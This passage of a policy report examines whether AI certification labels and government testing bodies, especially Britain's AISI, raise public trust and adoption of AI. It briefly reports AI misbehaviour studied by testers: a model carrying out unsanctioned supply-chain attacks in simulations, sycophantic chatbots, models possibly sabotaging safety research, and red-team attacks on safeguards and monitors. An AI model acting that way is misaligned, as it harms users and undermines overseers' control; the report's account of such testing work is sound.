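Trust was slightly lower with a certificate or a proof, though not by a meaningful amount. The study's title asks whether verification might be "decisive" for investing, but neither of the team's two statistical tests found a difference in investment. The median investment looks higher for the AI with a proof, but each group had only about 130 people, whose choices ranged from nothing to the full €100,000, so chance alone could easily produce gaps of this size between the three AI advisers. In an exploratory comparison, people invested more with the human adviser than with the three AIs taken together.

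Participants also failed to distinguish strong evidence from weak. In the worked example, a pass from the strict test should raise a person's belief much more than a pass from the lenient one. Yet participants trusted the two systems equally, even though the TÜV certificate covered only the standards and processes behind the AI, while the proof guaranteed its results. If the public generally reacts this way, a testing body would get no more credit with ordinary users for a rigorous evaluation than for a superficial one, and would need other reasons to be rigorous.

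The wording may explain part of the null result. Tausch and colleagues told people that the TÜV certificate did not ensure that the adviser functioned correctly, and that the proof did not ensure appropriate standards and processes. De Almeida and colleagues, by contrast, told participants that a panel of experts had verified the system against criteria for trustworthy AI. Unsurprisingly, the unqualified endorsement reassured people more than the qualified one. AISI's reports resemble the qualified one, since AISI gives no warranty and declines to call any model safe. These caveats are honest, but they may make the reports less reassuring than AISI's supporters hope.

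Another explanation is that labels help while people's trust is low and stop helping once it passes a "trust tipping point". According to Tausch and colleagues, the 2024 seal study used this idea from earlier research to explain its own null result. The idea might also explain why Scharowski and colleagues found larger gains when the stakes were high, whereas de Almeida and colleagues, who adapted scenarios from the Swiss study, found that stakes made no difference. In the Swiss survey, trust in the high-stakes systems started 17 points lower than in the low-stakes ones, so it had more room to rise. In the British sample, trust in the two kinds of system started within about a third of a point of each other on a seven-point scale. Low initial trust may therefore matter more than high stakes. The robo-adviser result doesn't fit this explanation well, though, because trust there began near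 the middle of the scale and still didn't change.

People may also overestimate how much certificates matter to them. Tausch and colleagues cite survey research in which about 71% of investors who had used robo-advisers called professional designations very important in choosing a financial adviser. But in their own experiment, certification hardly changed what people did with the imaginary money. Polls in which large majorities say testing would reassure them could overstate its effect for the same reason.

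### Trust in the issuer

The seals in the 2024 study had no general effect, but they did raise trust in the AI among participants who trusted the institution that issued them. This makes sense, because a person who can't judge an AI system can't judge an audit of it either, so a label gives them a reason to trust the system only if they already trust the auditor.

Scharowski and colleagues' interviews with 12 people before their survey support this. The interviewees wanted to know who wrote the criteria and who awarded the label, and they insisted that auditors should have no financial ties to the companies. One wanted the issuer to be a non-governmental organisation without "any vested interest". In interviews for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), one person wanted a central issuer so that companies could not make up their own labels. Others were content as long as they could read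 the criteria and check for themselves. Few members of the public would check, but publishing the criteria lets experts and journalists do it for them. AISI keeps many of its methods confidential, so it has to rely more on its reputation.

Wischnewski and colleagues could not randomly assign people to trust a seal's issuer. People who trust certifying institutions may be more trusting in general, or may know more about how audits work, and either could account for the difference. A proper test would put the same label on the same product and vary only the name of the issuer. A trusted issuer may not be enough, because TÜV's name did not raise trust in the AI in the robo-adviser study, even though TÜV is about as familiar and well regarded as any tester in Germany.

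Biały and colleagues found a similar pattern outside certification. In the studies they reviewed, trust in institutions could substitute for confidence in AI, so a patient might trust a diagnostic system because they trust the health service that uses it. With a government testing body, distrust could carry over as well as trust. If a tester in the United States seemed to be controlled by the White House, its approval might reassure the president's supporters but have no effect on everyone else, or make them more suspicious. Overall trust could then stay the same while the use of AI divided along party lines.

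### Systems without a label

Labeling one AI system can make people less willing to use another that has no label. In their third experiment, de Almeida and colleagues had each participant rate two AI systems. One system carried a label for half of the participants, and the other never carried one. The table shows average intention to use each system on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Participants | System that could carry a label | System that never had a label |
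|---|---|---|
| Saw a label | 4.04 | 3.03 |
| Saw no label | 3.40 | 3.32 |

The label raised intended use of the system that carried it by 0.64 points, but people who had seen the label reported 0.29 points lower intended use of the other system, a decrease almost half as large as the gain. They also rated the other system's competence 0.3 points lower, while the change in affective trust was too small to distinguish from chance.

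If one product in four had a label, and each of the other three lost as much intended use as the second system did in this experiment, total intended use would fall, which would weaken the claim that testing speeds up adoption. This is a crude extrapolation from an experiment with only two products. The researchers also stated that the second system "has not received a certification label", which no seller would advertise.

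Pfeuffer's participants judged unlabelled products less harshly, rating them about the same as products with a yellow light. They apparently assumed that a product they knew nothing about was average. This may be because a traffic light has a colour for bad products, so people had no reason to read a missing light as a failure. When a label is given only to products that pass, people can't tell whether an unlabelled product failed or its maker never applied.

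The spillover benefits users if the labelled systems are better, because it steers people towards them. De Almeida and colleagues warn that it becomes a problem if certification is slow or biased in who receives it. Government testers concentrate on the few companies at the frontier, and most testers depend on agreements with those companies. If their tests worked like labels, they could give the largest developers an advantage over smaller domestic companies, including some that a national model programme funds, because nobody had tested the smaller companies' models.

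### What happens once people use the system

All the effects so far come from people who had never used the product. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect* summarises an online study in which 644 participants worked with an AI that identified bacterial infestations. Before they began, participants with a certified system trusted it more than those with an uncertified one (3.53 against 3.19) and were slightly less vigilant. After they had used it, the certificate no longer had a direct effect on trust, and the system's actual reliability mattered most.

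When a certified system performed badly, people felt more let down than they did by an uncertified one, and their trust fell as a result. OwnYourAI, which sells AI consulting, gives no figure for the size of this effect. But the study also found that, with an unreliable system, people who had seen a certificate were better at following the AI's advice when it was correct. The certificate apparently stopped some of them from dismissing all its advice after a few mistakes.

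Tausch and colleagues also predicted a backlash, in which a loss would hurt trust most when the adviser had a certificate or a proof. They told half of their participants that the adviser had gained 10% a year over five years and the other half that it had lost 3% a year. The investment result affected trust substantially, and much more than certification did, but the adviser's level of assurance only partly influenced how participants reacted to the result. A backlash is therefore plausible, but the evidence for it is limited.

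One cause of disappointment is that people assume a certificate covers more than it does. Tausch and colleagues describe research from the early days of online shopping on WebTrust, a seal that certified a shop's business practices and security. Customers who saw it expected better products. Similarly, if a testing body reported that a frontier model's safeguards against bioweapons were strong, some users would probably assume that its medical or legal advice was reliable, and might blame the tester when it wasn't.

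A plain statement of how well a system works may be more useful than a seal. In an experiment reported in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, 2024), people tried to detect lies with help from an AI adviser. When the adviser was poor and they were not told so, they did worse than they would have alone. Their performance recovered when they were told how effective the adviser was. A good adviser helped people whether or not they knew how good it was. The information helped by stopping people from relying on a bad system. It was also much easier to apply than most test results, because it concerned the task people were doing.

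Information that changes trust doesn't always change behaviour. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a sycophantic AI, meaning one that flatters users and takes their side. They saw either no label, a basic notice that they were talking to an AI, or a stronger warning about its sycophancy or its impact. The basic notice made no difference. The stronger warnings lowered trust by between 0.11 and 0.18 standard deviations and made people slightly less inclined to return, but had only a limited effect on how far the AI's advice swayed them.

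This large experiment tested a warning, and people may react differently to a certificate. But it used live conversations, and it found much smaller changes in trust than the studies in which people read about invented products and then filled in a form. Labels probably have much less effect when people can judge the product itself.

### From labels to government test reports

Government testing bodies write technical reports, which most people are unlikely to come across. In the experiments, researchers showed participants the label and explained it. One of the Swiss interviewees admitted that they often don't read such messages and dismissed the criteria as "all blah blah blah". Others worried that there would be too many labels to tell apart, as has happened with organic food. The effects measured in the experiments are therefore close to an upper limit for what the same label would do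 in a shop or an app store.

More detail might increase trust, but only if readers can easily tell that it is reassuring. The label that listed seven requirements raised trust more than the simple one, by 0.41 points for affective trust and 0.55 for cognitive trust, but its list of reassuring headings was still easy to understand. Readers told that a model completed some share of a set of hacking exercises would need someone to explain whether that result is good or bad.

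Government safety tests would also cover different things. The Digital Trust Label covers security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. The Swiss interviewees worried a great deal about their data, but only 55% of the survey's participants agreed that the label addressed their concerns about AI. Interviewees also complained that it didn't show how accurate a system was, and some thought this omission could encourage "blind trust". Tests for hacking and bioweapons would probably address the concerns of even fewer people.

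Certificates also go out of date. A company that earns the Digital Trust Label keeps it for three years, with two audits in that time. Brecker's team interviewed AI experts in industry and academia and found that AI systems keep changing in ways that undermine the validity of an assessment, so they need ongoing reassessment. A developer can replace a frontier model several times in three years, and this would be harder to notice from a label than from a report with a date on it.

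Most of these experiments also studied consumers, and the professionals who read a testing body's reports may respond more strongly. In Pfeuffer's study, participants who rated their own knowledge of AI highly gave products with green traffic lights better ratings, and those with red lights worse ratings, than other participants did. Pfeuffer cautions that some of this pattern could come from people already giving the lowest possible scores. If the pattern holds up, test results would have more influence on a procurement team than on the public.

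## Whether more trust leads to more use of AI

The fourth premise of the argument for testing is that people who come to trust AI more also use it more. The label experiments can't settle this because they mostly measured intentions, and adoption means actual use. The answer depends a lot on who is deciding. A person can start or stop using a chatbot on a whim, while a firm has to consider cost, staff and liability. A hospital or school system chooses for people who often have no say.

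### Why individuals use AI they do not trust

Microsoft publishes the most widely quoted figures on AI use. It uses anonymised data collected by its own software to estimate the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period, adjusting for differences in devices and internet access. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) put the world figure at 17.8% for the first quarter of 2026, up from 16.3% in the second half of 2025. The figure rose to 18.8% in the second quarter, according to a September 2026 report by the Thai news service RYT9.

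The American figure rose from 28.3% to 31.3% and then to 33.0% over the same period. The last figure comes from *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Almost two-thirds of Americans kept telling pollsters during this time that AI was moving too fast, so a fall in public concern did not bring in the new users.

The largest international survey on the subject, which the University of Melbourne ran with the accounting firm KPMG, also found use combined with distrust. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports answers from more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, collected from November 2024 to January 2025 (University of Melbourne, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*). 66% said they intentionally used AI on a regular or semi-regular basis, and 54% were wary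 of trusting it, so at least 20% were both regular or semi-regular users and wary. In the 17 countries that the team had also surveyed in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, people became less trusting and more worried as use of AI grew.

One explanation is that people judge AI's usefulness separately from its safety and social effects, so someone can believe that chatbots are bad for democracy but good at summarising a lease. Gillespie and colleagues found that people had more trust in AI's technical ability to give helpful output than in its safety, security and effect on society.

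Most of the risks that government testing bodies study affect people whether or not they use AI themselves. Someone who fears that AI will help terrorists build a weapon can avoid using it to write emails, but they lose the benefit and remain in about as much danger. This is a reason to expect good test results on those risks to have little effect on personal use, even among people who read and believe them.

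Some people also use AI because they feel they have to. In the survey, 48% of employees worried about being left behind if they didn't use AI at work. Most relied on free public tools rather than ones their employer provided, and 56% had used AI at work without knowing whether they were allowed to.

About two-thirds (66%) of the employees surveyed had relied on AI output without evaluating it, and 56% had made mistakes in their work because of AI. In practice, then, many of them trust AI with specific tasks, whatever they say about AI in general. A general question about trust is therefore a poor guide to how a person will use AI at work.

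### The measured link between safeguards, trust and acceptance

Gillespie and colleagues found a strong statistical link between confidence in institutions and trust in AI, and supporters of testing could reasonably cite it. The team used structural equation modelling, in which researchers diagram what they think influences what, then use survey answers to estimate the strength of each link. In their diagram, four drivers lead to trust, and trust leads to acceptance of AI.

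| Driver | Link to trust | Direct link to acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions: adequate laws, and confidence in those who develop and use AI | 0.62 | 0.17 |
| Expected benefits | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| AI literacy | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Perceived risks | −0.08 | −0.05 |

The link from trust to acceptance is 0.43. If these coefficients are standardised, as is usual for this kind of diagram, a person who scores one standard deviation higher on the institutional measure would score 0.62 standard deviations higher on trust, other things being equal. The institutional measure's effect on acceptance through trust is then about 0.27 (0.62 × 0.43). Adding its direct link of 0.17 gives a total of 0.44, compared with 0.32 for expected benefits and less than 0.1 in size for perceived risks.

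If the causal directions in the diagram are right, a testing body could increase acceptance a lot by making people feel that someone competent is in charge, but would increase it very little by merely persuading them that a particular risk is lower.

But the institutional measure covers much more than testing. It combines the belief that current laws make AI safe with confidence in governments, universities, hospitals, commercial organisations and big technology companies to develop and use AI in the public interest. Saying that technology companies will use AI for the public good is close to saying that you trust AI, so some of the 0.62 may come from asking people nearly the same question twice. The model explains 79% of the variation in trust, which is very high for a survey of attitudes and is consistent with the measures overlapping.

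A larger problem is that the team asked each person everything at one time. A cross-sectional survey like this can show that trust and acceptance go together, but not which came first. People who use AI and like it may come to trust it, and then view the laws that govern it more favorably. The Rutgers survey of Americans found that confidence rose with use, which hints at something similar. A cheerful temperament, a good income, or a habit of agreeing with survey statements, which varies between countries, could also raise all the scores at once. The researchers chose the direction of the arrows in their diagram from earlier theory, and a diagram with some arrows reversed might fit the same answers equally well. A better study would follow the same people over time, or randomly assign people to learn about real safeguards and then record what they use.

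Acceptance in this study also differs from use. It means approving of AI in society, and 72% of respondents accepted AI to some degree. Confidence in the organisations that develop and deploy AI correlated with trust at 0.54 but with use at only 0.40, which corresponds to about 16% of the variation in use. In the study's model of employees' use of AI at work, the strongest predictor was AI literacy, which covers training, knowledge and skill. A government that wants more people to use AI might therefore have more effect by teaching them how to use it.

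The survey also asked which safeguards would make people more willing to trust an AI system. Assurance by an independent third party came last of the eight listed, though 74% said it would. Laws and policies on responsible use reached 84%, and the right to withhold one's data 86%. People seem to prefer rights they can exercise themselves, and rules that bind the organisation, over an outside expert's opinion. KPMG, which helped pay for the study, sells such assurance, so the low ranking doesn't appear to reflect the sponsor's interests.

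### Countries with and without a testing body

If testing increased AI use by building trust, countries with a testing body might use AI more than similar countries without one. Seven of the top 25 countries in Microsoft's ranking for the first quarter of 2026 have their own member in the international network of testing bodies. Japan also has one but ranks 48th. The table shows these eight countries and a few others for comparison.

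| Country | Own body in the network | Share using AI | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | No | 70.1% | 1 |
| Singapore | Yes | 63.4% | 2 |
| Norway | No | 48.6% | 3 |
| Ireland | Only through the EU | 48.4% | 4 |
| France | Yes | 47.8% | 5 |
| United Kingdom | Yes | 42.2% | 8 |
| Australia | Yes | 39.5% | 11 |
| Canada | Yes | 37.3% | 15 |
| South Korea | Yes | 37.1% | 16 |
| United States | Yes | 31.3% | 21 |
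| Germany | Only through the EU | 31.1% | 23 |
| Japan | Yes | 22.5% | 48 |

Among the top 25, the seven countries with their own body average 42.7%, and the other 18 average 39.5%. Without Singapore, the first group's average falls to 39.2%, just below the second group's. The European Union's AI Office is also a member of the network, and if every EU country counts as having a testing body, the countries with one average 38.8% and those without average 44.5%. Because the result reverses depending on how EU countries are classified, the comparison provides little evidence of any effect.

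Larger testing bodies don't go with higher rankings either. Britain's AISI is larger than its counterparts in France and Singapore, but Britain ranks below both. The pattern is about the same in partial figures for the second quarter. *La France vient de progresser sur le classement mondial de l'IA* (Rakt, 2026) reported that the Emirates reached 73.3% and South Korea 40.6%, while France moved up to fourth place with 49.6%.

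Growth in use might be a fairer test than the level of use, since rich countries had a head start. Between the second half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, use rose by an average of 3.4 percentage points in the seven countries with their own body and 2.9 points in the other 18. This time South Korea accounts for the difference, with a rise of 6.4 points. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption 2025* attributed South Korea's earlier surge to government policies, models that had improved at Korean, and features that appealed to consumers.

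Japan's recent growth in AI use fits the same explanation. According to Microsoft, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered about half the questions correctly on a standard knowledge test in Japanese, compared with 70% in English. GPT-5 scored 87% in Japanese on a harder version, slightly above its English score. Japan has had a testing body since early 2024, but use picked up as the models improved in Japanese.

Several other things would distort the comparison even if the numbers lined up neatly:

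- Income. Anthropic found that a country with 1% higher GDP per head had about 0.7% higher use of its Claude models, adjusted for population. On that pattern a country twice as rich would use Claude about 60% more. Rich countries are also the ones that can afford a testing body. Income clearly isn't everything, since Americans are richer than the Spanish and use AI less.
- Age. More than 80% of people under 35 in the Melbourne survey used AI regularly, against fewer than half of those aged 55 or over. The Emirates have a young population and Japan has one of the oldest in the world.
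- Access. In the Global South 65.7% of people have internet access and 48.2% have basic digital skills, against 90.1% and 70.1% in the Global North.
- Date of founding. Most of the bodies started in 2023 or 2024, and Microsoft's country figures begin in 2025, so there is no "before" to compare with. Australia is the exception. Its government announced an institute in November 2025, when about 37% of working-age Australians were already using AI.

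The ranking is rough. According to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026), some countries are given a regional average because they lack their own data, and the measure leaves out AI features built into other software. Other measures produce a different order. Israel came first for Claude use per head in an earlier Anthropic ranking but is 13th in Microsoft's. Australia led the Claude ranking by July 2026, according to Tarre's *Australia tops Claude usage per capita, Anthropic says* (2026), but is only 11th for AI use overall.

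In some comparisons, higher trust in AI goes with higher use. The Decoder cites a 2025 poll by the public relations firm Edelman in which 67% of people in the Emirates trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States. The gap in use is about as wide. This is the strongest country-level evidence for the fourth premise, but the Emirates built that trust without a body in the testing network. They had appointed a minister for AI in 2017 and spent years promoting the technology. If trust does raise use, governments evidently have other ways to build trust, and promotion may be quicker than testing.

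The evidence comparing rich and poor countries conflicts. Gillespie and colleagues found more trust in emerging economies than in advanced ones (57% against 39%) and more regular use (80% against 58%). Microsoft's figures show less use in the Global South (15.4%) than in the Global North (27.5%). The two groupings of countries aren't identical, but that can hardly explain such a large gap. More likely, the survey reached people in emerging economies who were already online and relatively well educated. Among people with a good internet connection, trust and use seem to rise together, but the population as a whole includes people without a connection, who can't use AI however much they trust it.

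The American experience also gives governments reason to doubt that building models at home will raise adoption. The United States leads the world in frontier models and computing infrastructure but ranked 24th in AI use at the end of 2025.

### What stops firms

A firm has more reason than an individual to care about assurance, because it may be liable for what an AI system does to its customers and often commits to a product for years. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, has called ethical concerns a major barrier for business leaders.

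In official surveys, firms cite practical obstacles to using AI more often than concerns about trust or safety. *Management practices and the adoption of technology and artificial intelligence in UK firms*, from the UK's Office for National Statistics, found that the three most common barriers in 2023 were difficulty finding a use for AI (39% of firms), cost (21%) and a lack of expertise (16%). In the United States, *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney et al., 2024) used a Census Bureau survey and found that the main reason firms gave for not using AI was that it didn't apply to their business.

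Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, gets a somewhat different answer because it asks only firms that considered AI and then didn't adopt it. These firms also tend to cite a lack of expertise most often, but many mention doubts about the legal consequences or data protection.

A firm that sees no use for AI has no reason to ask whether it is safe. Lack of trust becomes an obstacle only for firms that have found a use for AI, can pay for it and have someone to run it. Legal and safety doubts may therefore hold back a small share of all firms but a large share of those close to buying. The share of all firms held back may well have grown since 2023, because AI agents can now do far more kinds of work and fewer firms can plausibly say that AI has nothing to offer them.

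Even these firms, like the family doctors worried about oversight, need more information than a frontier safety test provides. A solicitor's office, for example, also needs to know where its clients' data goes.

When a firm holds off buying AI because it doesn't trust the technology, its staff may already be using public AI tools, which are less secure than those the firm could buy. Nearly half of the employees in the Melbourne survey had put company information into a public AI tool, and only two in five said their employer had a policy on generative AI.

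### Britain's plan for an assurance market

The British government has a separate policy for these more ordinary doubts, covering AI assurance, the wider work of checking AI systems and reporting on them, including audits, tests and certification. In September 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, a plan to help private firms sell such checks. While AISI tests a handful of frontier models, an assurance firm might examine the recruitment software one employer has bought, with that employer's data and applicants.

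A company that buys an AI audit has little way to know whether the auditor is any good, and a bad auditor can charge less. The government's roadmap therefore aims to turn AI assurance into a profession. The government planned to bring together organisations to write a voluntary code of ethics, a list of the skills an assurer needs, and guidance on what information a developer should hand over. Formal certification of assurers could follow later. The plan also included an £11 million fund for new methods of assurance.

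Its economic case rests on *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), in which the department counted 524 firms selling AI assurance in the UK. It estimated that they employed more than 12,000 people and contributed about £1 billion in gross value added (the value of their output minus the goods and services used up in producing it). The department thought the market could exceed £6.5 billion by 2035 if the government acted to remove obstacles.

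These figures measure the size of the market for AI assurance, not how much assurance increases firms' purchases of AI. The market could grow sixfold because assurance gave buyers confidence, or because regulators and insurers started to require paperwork. In the second case, assurance would add to the cost of adopting AI as well as encouraging it. To separate the two explanations, the government would need to compare AI purchases by similar firms with and without access to assurance.

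Another weakness of the assurance market, which AISI avoids, is that companies usually pay their own examiners. The Swiss interviewees who wanted auditors to have no financial ties to the companies would have found this hard to accept.

### Approval and confidence in medicine

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), makes the most developed argument that regulation can increase demand. In *Confidence Games* (2009), he argues that the market for some products would be much smaller without a regulator controlling which ones can be sold. Economists, by contrast, often treat a regulator as a barrier that keeps products off the market.

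Medicines are his main example. A patient who recovers after taking a pill can't tell whether the pill did it, because many people recover anyway, and one who gets worse can't tell whether a different pill would have helped. Buyers therefore learn slowly from experience, and sellers of useless drugs can stay in business. If patients and doctors can't tell good drugs from bad ones, they may stop trying new drugs, including the good ones. When a regulator refuses to approve drugs that don't work, buyers have more reason to believe that a drug on sale works. The regulator also discourages companies from submitting weak products. More people are then willing to try new drugs.

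The mechanism is the same as in the earlier example of the cautious person and the strict test, and it depends on a credible threat of refusal.

The history of medicine offers mixed support for the argument. From 1962, American law required companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs reaching the market then fell by more than half, and concluded that patients lost more from missing good drugs than they gained from avoiding useless ones. Critics have replied that the law can't account for the whole fall, because new drugs also became rarer in other countries around that time. Peltzman's method also may not test Carpenter's point, because a count of new drugs over eight years wouldn't measure confidence in the whole system of medicine, which built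 up over decades.

Covid vaccines provided a rough test of how official approval affects individuals' decisions. Americans had been receiving the Pfizer vaccine under an emergency authorisation since December 2020. In a June 2021 poll by the health research organisation KFF, about three in ten unvaccinated adults said they would be more likely to get a vaccine that had full FDA approval. The Pfizer vaccine received full approval that August. When KFF then asked people who had recently had their first dose about their reasons, many more cited the Delta variant and full hospitals than cited the approval. The test is imperfect because the public had already watched the vaccine in use for eight months, but people again seem to have overestimated how much official approval would matter to them.

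Approval had a clearer effect on institutions. Within days the Pentagon made vaccination compulsory for American troops, and other employers used the approval to justify their own requirements. A regulator's approval is more useful to an official who has to defend a decision to lawyers and colleagues than to a private person. If AI testing raises adoption, it seems most likely to do so through purchasing departments and public bodies that need something to cite in support of their decisions.

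Carpenter's argument would still apply only weakly to today's testing bodies, because most of them, unlike the FDA, can't block a product. Tests for frontier risks also measure only harm, while the FDA requires evidence of benefit, so doctors can take its approval as a sign that a drug is worth prescribing.

### Hospitals and schools

A Swedish trial found evidence that AI can improve breast cancer screening. The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to screening by radiologists who used AI or to standard screening by two radiologists without it. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports that screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and that AI did not increase false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though that difference could be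 due to chance. Interim results had also shown that AI cut the work of reading the scans by 44%.

A hospital manager can act on this result because the trial measured both the benefit and the most obvious harm in the same patients. It compared the system with the care they would otherwise have received, in the setting where the hospital would use it. A country where only one radiologist reads each scan would need its own comparison, but it could measure the same outcomes.

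Public trust in AI has little effect on a hospital's decision to use AI to read scans. Patients rarely choose the software, and they may be content to leave the choice to the hospital. In the Melbourne survey, between 78% and 88% had at least moderate confidence in universities and healthcare organisations to develop and use AI in the public interest, while only 58% to 65% had that confidence in their government. If the software has done well in a trial, the hospital may need little help from a government tester to reassure its patients.

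Schools have no such evidence. In September 2026 the two largest school districts in the United States restricted students' use of generative AI, as Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026). New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students. The two districts are among the largest customers an education company could have.

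Frontier safety tests wouldn't settle whether to lift these bans. A school board might value evidence that a chatbot resists attempts to extract bomb-making instructions, and tests of how chatbots treat vulnerable teenagers would be more relevant. But the board also has to decide whether children learn more with the chatbot than without it. *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (Education Week, 2026) describes a Stanford review of 1,686 papers that found only 52 studies that could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, though neither use helped consistently. Students can use the same model in both ways, so even a perfect test of the model wouldn't show a school board how its own students were using it.

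## The United Kingdom: a well-funded tester without legal powers

Bloomberg has described AISI as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). But AISI can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. Ministers set it up as a directorate, or internal division, of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). No Act of Parliament defines its job, so ministers could change its name and remit without a vote.

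In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT. According to the Institute for Government, a British research organisation, responsibility for AI went to the Cabinet Office and a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* adds that the government's dealings with AISI were moving to the Cabinet Office. AISI's website still listed it under DSIT at the end of November, so its formal home is unclear, though in practice it has moved closer to the prime minister.

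### Mandate, money and staff

The UK government founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023 to cover both safety and security, and hoped that evidence about AI's risks would provide a basis for international governance. In early 2024 the institute listed evaluating models, before and after release, as its first function and basic safety research as its second. It then had about two dozen researchers.

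DSIT said it renamed the institute in February 2025 to emphasise serious risks with security implications, according to Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. AISI also gained a team to study criminal misuse. Critics had already accused the government of caring less about safety, partly because Britain had just joined the United States in refusing to sign an international agreement on AI.

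The renaming has changed AISI's research less than critics feared. AISI dropped bias and freedom of speech as topics, but it has since published work on whether chatbots misinform voters, why they flatter users and whether models would sabotage safety research. It also ran a pilot study with the government's Future of Work Unit on how much AI speeds up common office tasks, a topic that has little to do with security.

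AISI's exact funding is unclear. The taskforce that became AISI started with £100 million in 2023. In October 2026 the government announced an additional £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). This appears to be a total for several years, since the Treasury marked another item "per year" but not this one. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) gives a larger figure of £500 million, but that also covers cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, so it is not a figure for AISI's budget alone.

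The technical team had grown to more than 30 researchers by May 2024. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with recruiting top technical people into government even though it pays less than private companies. AISI could easily lose them, because the companies whose models it tests are also the most likely to hire them. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says two things have made AISI's work possible, access to talent and voluntary cooperation, and wants the government to protect both.

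### What developers give and what they get

Adam Beaumont, then AISI's director, wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* (2025) that AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models by December 2025. He said developers kept cooperating because the tests were rigorous and based on real risks. Developers also have reason to cooperate because they get skilled testers who know things about attackers that only a government knows, and they remain free to ignore the results. Cooperating also earns them some goodwill from a government that might one day regulate them.

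Some companies give AISI more than access to a model. AISI's agreement with Google DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory, provides for shared data and joint publications. They work together on subjects such as monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Another AISI team attacks the systems that frontier companies use to monitor their own AI internally. An outsider could hardly do such work without a company's help. But AISI then has to publish findings about its own research partners, whose continued cooperation it needs.

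AISI used to handle this partly by leaving out names. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* found that AISI had published only two detailed evaluations but had reported results for 22 anonymous models. Attackers made 1.8 million attempts to get past those models' safeguards, and more than 62,000 of them (about 3.4%) produced harmful behaviour. Every model failed some of the time. The results were useful evidence of an industry-wide problem, but without names, a customer choosing between two of the models couldn't use them to tell which was safer.

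The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the AI Security Institute (AISI) first published in December 2025, also describes the industry as a whole, covering models released between 2022 and October 2025. According to the technology news site DIGIT, the report found that success on apprentice-level hacking tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, when a model also completed an expert-level task for the first time. The length of some hacking tasks that AI could complete alone was doubling roughly every eight months, and by May 2026 AISI had found that the doubling was getting faster. A trend like this can help officials decide how fast to repair weak points in hospital networks, but it gives ordinary users no particular reason to trust the product they have.

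By 2026 AISI was naming more of the models it tested. On 28 September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people's systems rely on. The result was unflattering to OpenAI, a leading partner of AISI.

### The access dispute of autumn 2026

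AISI had started to lose access before any request from Washington became public. Earlier in 2026 the US government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Stan. Anthropic then announced Mythos 5.1 as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and did not give it to AISI. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

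On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day.

A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to secure US systems before partners received the models. That is a reasonable argument for a short delay, because a model that is good at finding software flaws puts anyone who has not yet fixed theirs at risk. The official also said the policy applied "because they're American companies", a reason that could justify withholding the models from AISI indefinitely.

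Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment on the request, and neither publicly defended AISI's access. Anthropic appeared to have complied with the request. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that it was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI. In its Mythos 5.1 announcement, Anthropic had said it was working with the US government to reach more domestic and international partners "as quickly as possible".

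The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had changed its mind. Under the new position, as described in the Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), developers were allowed but not obliged to share models with AISI before release.

The 17 days usually given as the length of the dispute is the time between two newspaper reports. AISI's loss of access lasted longer, at least in Anthropic's case, because the company had already held back Mythos 5.1.

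In this case a foreign government intervened, and the companies went along with it or kept quiet. They evidently gave more weight to a request from the White House than to their memoranda with the British government. Most warnings about voluntary testing concern a different risk, that a company will stop cooperating because it expects a bad result.

A British law might not have changed the outcome. Parliament could require developers to submit a model before selling it in the UK, which would help if a company were reluctant. But if the US government told the company not to share the model, the company would probably delay its British launch. The parliamentary committee acknowledged that most leading models come from firms in the United States and China, outside UK jurisdiction.

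AISI can still test a model that is already on sale, much as any customer could. It would then be testing the public version with the safeguards on, and the developer could no longer fix a fault before release. The dispute did not stop AISI from publishing its GPT-6 Astra report, which came out four days after the Politico story. On this occasion, AISI also did not go easy on a company whose cooperation it was in danger of losing.

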